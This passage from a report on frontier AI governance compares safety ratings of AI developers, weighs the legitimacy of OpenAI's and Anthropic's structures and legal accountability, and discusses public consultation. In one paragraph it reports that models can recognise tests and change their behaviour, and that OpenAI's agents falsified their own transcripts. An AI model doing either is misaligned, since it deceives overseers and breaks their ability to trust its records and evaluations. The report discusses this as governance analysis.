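| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not rated | Not rated |
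| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not rated | Not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not rated | Not rated |

The panel also had no inside access, and it based its grades largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered it took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also lets a company present evidence that the panel would otherwise miss.

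Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be fair for some indicators, since such a company can't monitor every copy of its model. But releasing models this way doesn't prevent a company from writing a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among the companies that promised in 2024 to publish one and hadn't.

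Readers can check SaferAI's scores more closely than the Index, because SaferAI published its reasons for every score, while the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. One of the seven experts leads Encode, whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain review of OpenAI. The institute also rewards companies for cooperating with it. Its ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

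The grades may also respond slowly to changes in policy. The panel criticised Anthropic and its rivals for weakening their promises to pause, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse that part of its February rewrite. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the July before the rewrite, and 2.66 a year later. Anthropic may have improved enough elsewhere to offset the rewrite, but someone who looked only at the overall score would not know that the policy had changed.

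The Index and SaferAI's ratings both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and among the five companies rated by both, only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places in the overall order. Both also rate even the best company far below a good standard. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Index divides safety frameworks into the same four subjects as SaferAI, and both rely heavily on the same documents. The community working on ratings and audit proposals is also small, and Malcolm Murray, one of SaferAI's raters, co-wrote both the compliance review proposal and *Frontier AI Auditing*.

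SaferAI and the Index disagree much more about governance. SaferAI ranked xAI third of the five companies, Meta fourth and Google DeepMind last, while the Index ranked those three in the opposite order. SaferAI gave xAI credit for a written promise to protect whistleblowers. The Index's experts also considered how companies are structured and how they have treated employees who spoke up, and gave xAI a failing grade. Google DeepMind lost points with SaferAI because its framework contains little about who makes decisions. The Index gave it a better grade but similarly objected that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone except its executives could stop a release.

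## Judging legitimacy when no one is authorised to speak for those affected

A frontier developer could get the highest score in every safety rating and still struggle to explain who gave it the right to take risks on everyone else's behalf. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic's trustees must serve humanity's long-term benefit, but humanity did not appoint anyone at either company and cannot dismiss them. A reviewer of an elected government can check whether voters still consent, but a reviewer of a frontier developer cannot do the same because the people it affects have no body that could give or withdraw consent.

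*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Many of ChatGPT's users may trust OpenAI, but that trust could be misplaced, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI is legitimate in the normative sense.

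Six groups have some claim to be the constituency that could authorise a developer or withdraw its power.

| Group | What it can do now | Why that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Elect or remove some directors, sell their shares, sue | They profit from risks that fall mostly on other people |
| Users | Switch to a rival | They leave one at a time, and people who never signed up face many of the same risks |
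| Staff | Object, resign, talk to officials | Their pay and shares depend on the company |
| Citizens of the home state | Elect the legislators and attorneys general who oversee the company | Nearly everyone affected votes somewhere else |
| Everyone affected | Nothing collectively | Nobody can say in advance who belongs |
| Everyone subject to the company's power | Nothing collectively | It is unclear when a company's power over someone amounts to rule |

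Staff came closest to deciding who runs a developer when they helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, but they had no mandate to act for humanity. Californians have a better formal claim to speak for those affected, because they elect officials with real power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about one person in 200 worldwide lives in California.

### The boundary problem

In philosophy, the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to a group that makes decisions. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains why voting can't solve it. Before the first vote, someone has to decide who may vote. If another democratic body makes that decision, someone must already have chosen its members.

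The political theorist Robert Goodin begins *Proximity Principle, Adieu* by explaining why electorates are local. He argues that living close together matters only because neighbours usually deal with one another more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than strangers do. People who affect each other this way benefit from deciding some things jointly and from having standing rules, so that they needn't negotiate every dispute afresh. Goodin uses the example of a closed country, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival. If nothing that happened there affected anyone abroad, an electorate of Japanese residents would include everyone with a claim to vote.

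Distance no longer reliably indicates who affects whom, so Goodin turns to two other principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a law binds should have a say in making it. Both would give a say to people far beyond a state's borders, since states now have laws against counterfeiting and terrorism that apply to foreigners who never visit.

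This argument applies well to frontier AI. California alleges that OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites. If they did, distance didn't protect Australians. Australians also can't vote for or against the attorney general who is suing over the alleged intrusion.

Goodin took the all-affected principle furthest in a 2007 article, arguing that who a decision affects depends on which option is chosen. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that finds security flaws. Attackers may use a released model against some hospitals, while withholding it will leave other hospitals with flaws it would have found. Because nobody can list those affected before the decision is made, Goodin concluded that everyone whom any option might affect should have a say, which for a big enough decision means everyone in the world.

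Miller thinks the first step of this argument is wrong, because having a lot at stake does not always entitle someone to take part. Job applicants don't sit on the committee that chooses between them, and employees of a firm that bids for a government contract don't help to award it. Miller argues that affected people can usually demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also get a hearing, and in fewer cases a place among those who decide. This seems right for most of a developer's individual decisions, but it is less convincing for the company's overall direction, because a right to due consideration is worth little if nobody outside the company can check whether the company gave it.

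When people have a claim to take part, Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle, but he interprets it narrowly. A person is subject to power only if it shapes their life by opening some options and closing others, which a merely hypothetical prosecution by a foreign state does not do. By this standard, few people are subject to OpenAI today. Someone whose employer, bank and doctor all rely on the same model comes closer, because they can't escape its decisions by cancelling a subscription.

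Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, would restrict what a group may do instead of enlarging the group. Individuals may run their own lives without asking everyone else, provided they don't injure others, and Saunders applies the same condition to self-governing groups. This is attractive for AI because a firm limit on the risk a developer may impose would protect Australians without giving them seats on its board. But somebody has to set the limit and decide whether a given model exceeds it, and people will disagree about who that should be.

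Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy might put no limit on who can vote but should still limit what they can vote on. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that the Reform Acts, which gave more people the vote, came very late in Britain's democratisation, after limits on arbitrary rule and after the ruler had been made to answer to a small group. If the same order applies to frontier developers, a reviewer can look for limits on their power and for someone independent who can enforce them, long before anyone works out how to hold a global vote.

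### Who may sue on the public's behalf

Courts enforce limits of this kind only when someone with "standing", the legal right to bring a case, sues. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors owe those people no duty. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

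At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, stockholders would need 2% of the company, or $28 billion of stock, to sue to enforce this duty. Once OpenAI lists, $2 million of stock will be enough. At the price range Anthropic set for its own offering, that is about 25,600 to 28,600 shares, which a pension fund or a rich critic could easily afford. A listing therefore makes it much easier to sue, but winning would still be hard because Delaware's courts give PBC directors a lot of latitude. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack can't use this law unless it owns enough stock.

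Because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, Delaware's attorney general acts for its beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. No other official comes as close to having a mandate to represent everyone. But the voters who can replace her live in Delaware, which has about a million people, and neither she nor California's attorney general has to consult anyone abroad.

Some private people can also enforce a charity's duties. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained who they are in a ruling on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 1964 the California Supreme Court let people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, bring such cases, partly because attorneys general cannot practically police every charity alone. It excluded the general public to protect charities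 from harassing lawsuits. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American law that California's courts often follow, also includes the settlor, the person whose gift created the trust, among those who can sue.

If a charity's purpose is to benefit humanity, almost everyone is a beneficiary. Yet almost none of these beneficiaries can sue, while a rich donor can.

### What Musk v. Altman decided

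Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a closed, profit-seeking business.

OpenAI argued that a donor has no standing to sue, and that Musk had given most of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own a gift as soon as the donor hands it over. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied in part on an earlier case that allowed a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to sue when the university failed to appoint a suitable person. She wrote that denying standing to people who give through intermediaries would significantly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

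But Musk's right to sue depended on whether his gifts had created a trust. A gift can create one only if it is made for a specific purpose rather than for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and publish its work as open source. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the money came without conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The judge had called the question "a toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent who can't control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking (Fortune, 2025).

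The trial didn't settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that finding on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The cut-off dates for his claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, DW reported, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous finding and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal.

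No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original mission. Musk had wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. The verdict came during a hearing about those remedies. The ruling on standing may encourage other large donors to sue, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and other judges can disagree.

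The time limit is a weakness of relying on private lawsuits. When an organisation changes slowly, a potential plaintiff has no obvious day to act, and the time limit may pass before the change looks serious. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed by degrees, and that its breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). OpenAI replied that he had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019. Someone reviewing OpenAI's structure every year would have had to form a view of each step as it happened.

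Musk was an odd advocate for the public, since he owned a competing AI company. His lawsuit still did the public some good, because it led to Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models.

### A test that does not need an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane designed their test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, which affect billions of people who never elected them. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), which criticises their test, describes the problem behind it as a growing gap between the power of international institutions and the justification of their right to govern.

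Buchanan and Keohane first reject three simpler answers. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better but still not enough, because a poor democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, voters have little control over the officials who make most decisions, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require a worldwide political community that doesn't exist.

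They keep the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights as something a legitimate institution should normally have, and add four other requirements.

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustice, which at a minimum means violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must deliver the benefits that justify its existence. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
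- **Integrity:** its conduct must not show a pattern of egregious departures from its own procedures or major goals. Their main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
- **Openness to informed criticism:** outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge the other three, and to challenge who holds the institution to account and by what standards.

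The first three criteria are matters of degree, and the more fully an institution meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can fail one or two and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

Openness matters most in practice. Accountability alone isn't enough, because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donor countries, which does little for the people affected by its projects. When outsiders can't tell whether an institution has broken its own rules, they can still judge it by whether it refuses to provide the records. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer good reason to assume that something is wrong with it.

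### The test applied to OpenAI's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation is a good test case because it can halt a release for the sake of a mission to benefit everyone.

It has a little democratic consent, because the attorneys general of two American states accepted its role in the restructuring agreements. No other democracy took part, though the European Commission can now restrict OpenAI's models in the EU market.

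As far as anyone knows, the committee meets the standard of minimal moral acceptability, since nobody has shown that it persistently violates basic human rights. This standard is low, and Buchanan and Keohane expect it to rise as people agree on more.

Whether the committee provides a comparative benefit depends on the alternative. OpenAI is probably better with the committee than without it, since Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has delayed models. But the committee would be better still with its own full-time experts, and the Foundation has the right to ask the company for them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when an institution stays much less effective than it easily could be, the people in charge are either incompetent or not serious about its purpose. That judgement would be harsh after one year, but it becomes more plausible every year that the committee goes without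 staff.

The committee's integrity is harder to judge because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it follows its own procedures. OpenAI's safety framework is overdue for an update and its first public report on its mission appears to be late, but the company is mainly responsible for both.

The committee does worst on openness. It hasn't published any findings on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI hasn't published the two documents that define the committee's powers. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, such a persistent refusal creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate. OpenAI could do a lot to rebut that presumption, with little downside, by releasing both documents and by disclosing, some months after each launch, whether the committee had asked for a delay and why. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a model's weaknesses could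 help attackers and members may speak more frankly in private. But neither reason justifies withholding a contract about who can overrule whom.

On this evidence, the committee has a weak claim to legitimacy, more because of its secrecy than because of any known abuse. That calls for reform rather than abolition, which would leave even fewer safeguards against releasing a dangerous model.

### Objections to using the test on a company

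The most basic objection is that developers don't rule anyone. For Buchanan and Keohane, a legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow its rules even when they dislike a particular rule. Members of a club have such a reason because they agreed to join. OpenAI's terms of use bind its customers in roughly this way, but someone who has never used ChatGPT has no OpenAI rules to follow.

The objection is correct, but part of the test still applies because Buchanan and Keohane also treat legitimacy as a reason for others not to interfere with an institution, and governments have to decide whether to interfere with frontier developers. There is some precedent for extending the idea. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2015) cites research on the legitimacy of private and part-private schemes, particularly in environmental and social policy. Keohane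 later adapted the 2006 test to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. But a scheme that writes environmental standards for other firms resembles a government more than a company that sells a chatbot does.

Comparative benefit also works differently for a business. The WTO's defenders can argue that it provides benefits no state could provide alone. But if OpenAI closed, most of its customers would move to Anthropic or Google. To show a distinctive benefit, a developer usually claims to be more careful than its rivals, which is how Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause alone. Every developer can make that claim, and testing it would require knowing what the industry would be like without that developer. A reviewer does better to compare the developer with a version of itself that has stronger outside checks, since that alternative is easier to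 describe and the developer could adopt it.

Consent is also harder to establish for an AI developer than for an international organisation. States create international organisations by treaty and can usually leave. A developer needs only a certificate from Delaware, which issues them to companies of every kind without considering whether the public wants another frontier AI developer. Laws such as California's SB 53 are some evidence of consent, because they show that legislators know about these companies and have chosen to regulate them instead of banning them. But that evidence covers only one state, and a legislature's inaction may reflect delay rather than consent.

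Openness may also not reveal enough. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure works when secrecy is the problem, but works less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so even a company that published everything might accidentally mislead its critics. Rost assessed six arrangements for governing AI, from software that predicts reoffending to the voluntary commitments of frontier labs, and rated the labs' commitments the weakest design. Legitimacy was already strained with the reoffending software, which performs about as well as untrained volunteers. That suggests much of the problem is ordinary secrecy, which ordinary rules could fix. Rost made all the ratings alone, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis because the most capable systems in the sample also had the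 weakest institutions.

These objections give more reason to doubt a developer that does well on openness, because there might still be no one outside it who can make it change. They don't excuse a developer that does badly.

### Asking the public

With no one authorised to speak for those affected, several companies have tried asking people what they want. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes how Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for Claude's "constitution", the written principles Anthropic uses in training. The participants used Polis, a website that shows people one another's statements and looks for those that win support across groups with different views. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, but when it released Claude 3 the next year, it had added only one principle from the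 exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for research into democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The teams built prototypes, but OpenAI did not commit to using any of them. In 2025 it ran its own "collective alignment" survey, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked different answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where the two differed, it changed some passages of the Model Spec and left others unchanged.

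OpenAI convened its Nonprofit Commission in April 2025 to gather views on how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". In a short statement on the commission's report, OpenAI's board thanked the members and promised to keep listening. OpenAI then created a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups. Over the same months, the attorneys general were negotiating over who would control the company, but OpenAI did not ask the commission about that.

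A reviewer can learn a lot from the subjects on which outsiders are consulted. People outside the companies have helped to choose a chatbot's manners and a charity's priorities. No company appears to have asked a public panel whether to train a more powerful model, how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable or who should sit on its board. Cohen and Suzor warn that a company that sets the agenda can leave out whatever threatens its business. They cite interviews with people who work in AI, which suggest that commercial labs mostly ask for quick input on narrow questions.

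The choice of participants is also a problem. Anthropic's sample was entirely American, and about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere. A larger and more varied sample would help, but Cohen and Suzor point out that nobody knows who "the public" is for a general-purpose model, because new uses keep affecting new people. A vote can also miss a threat that falls mainly on a minority, even when everyone values the interest at stake. Most people want freedom from harassment, for example, but may not recognise a form they never experience.

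Suppose companies solved all of this. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the opinion of a country, or of the world, to within about three percentage points. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, draws such a sample and asks whether it should let a model run its research unsupervised. Seventy per cent say no. Larkfield has learned something important and reliable, but if it goes ahead anyway, the participants can't stop it, inspect its records, replace its directors or even call another meeting. They also couldn't have said yes on behalf of everyone else, because nobody else had asked them to.

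Small groups of strangers can have authority when an accepted institution gives it to them. The nine jurors in Musk's case represented California much less well than Anthropic's 1,000 participants represented the United States. Their finding still ended the trial, because a judge adopted it and her judgment bound both sides. Larkfield could give its panel some power by promising in its charter to follow the panel's decisions, much as Meta follows its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. That would limit Larkfield, but it would not make the panel humanity's representative, and Larkfield's owners could presumably change the charter.

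### The right to object

Cohen and Suzor think companies have concentrated too much on consultation and too little on contestability, the ability of outsiders to challenge a decision and get a response. Consultation usually takes place before a decision, on the company's terms, and aims for agreement. But people will go on disagreeing about what the public interest requires, and a process that aims for consensus can hide those who lost the argument or were never consulted. If outsiders can challenge a decision afterwards, people the consultation missed still have a chance to object. The company also has a reason to decide carefully, since it can't predict who will object.

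One proposal sets three conditions for legitimacy when no one is authorised to speak for those affected. People need to be able to organise, because a single user has neither the time nor the expertise to take on a developer. Power inside the company has to be divided so that someone other than the person who made a decision can reverse it. Critics need information that the company doesn't control.

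Civic groups have organised well around OpenAI, through coalitions such as EyesOnOpenAI. But the company's board and the Foundation's overlap so much that anyone who takes an objection from the company to the Foundation will mostly meet the same people. Independent information has come mainly from lawsuits and from reviewers whom OpenAI invited and whose reports it could redact.

Contestability can also be unfair, because organised and wealthy objectors have a large advantage. Elon Musk, who took OpenAI to trial over its mission, was one of the richest people in the world. Someone in a poor country who loses work or savings because of an AI system is unlikely to find the right office to complain to, let alone a lawyer. Rivals can also use objections to slow a competitor down, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing. Cohen and Suzor accept that not everyone should be able to challenge every decision,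 and that the right arrangements will vary with the system and its use.

Contestability has a practical advantage over consent for a reviewer, because it can be assessed without first defining humanity. The reviewer can check whether outsiders may file an objection, who must answer it and by when, and whether anyone independent of management can overturn the decision. Rost uses a similar standard, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, which requires that affected people have the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions.

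Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing a practice from domestic government, where agencies often have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Anthropic doesn't have to give such notice of changes to its safety policy. If it had posted its February 2026 rewrite as a draft a month earlier and published answers to the main objections, critics could have contested the loss of its promise to pause while the promise was still in force. Anthropic might still have made the same decision, but anyone reviewing the policy later could check whether its answers had held up. Urgent changes would need an exception.
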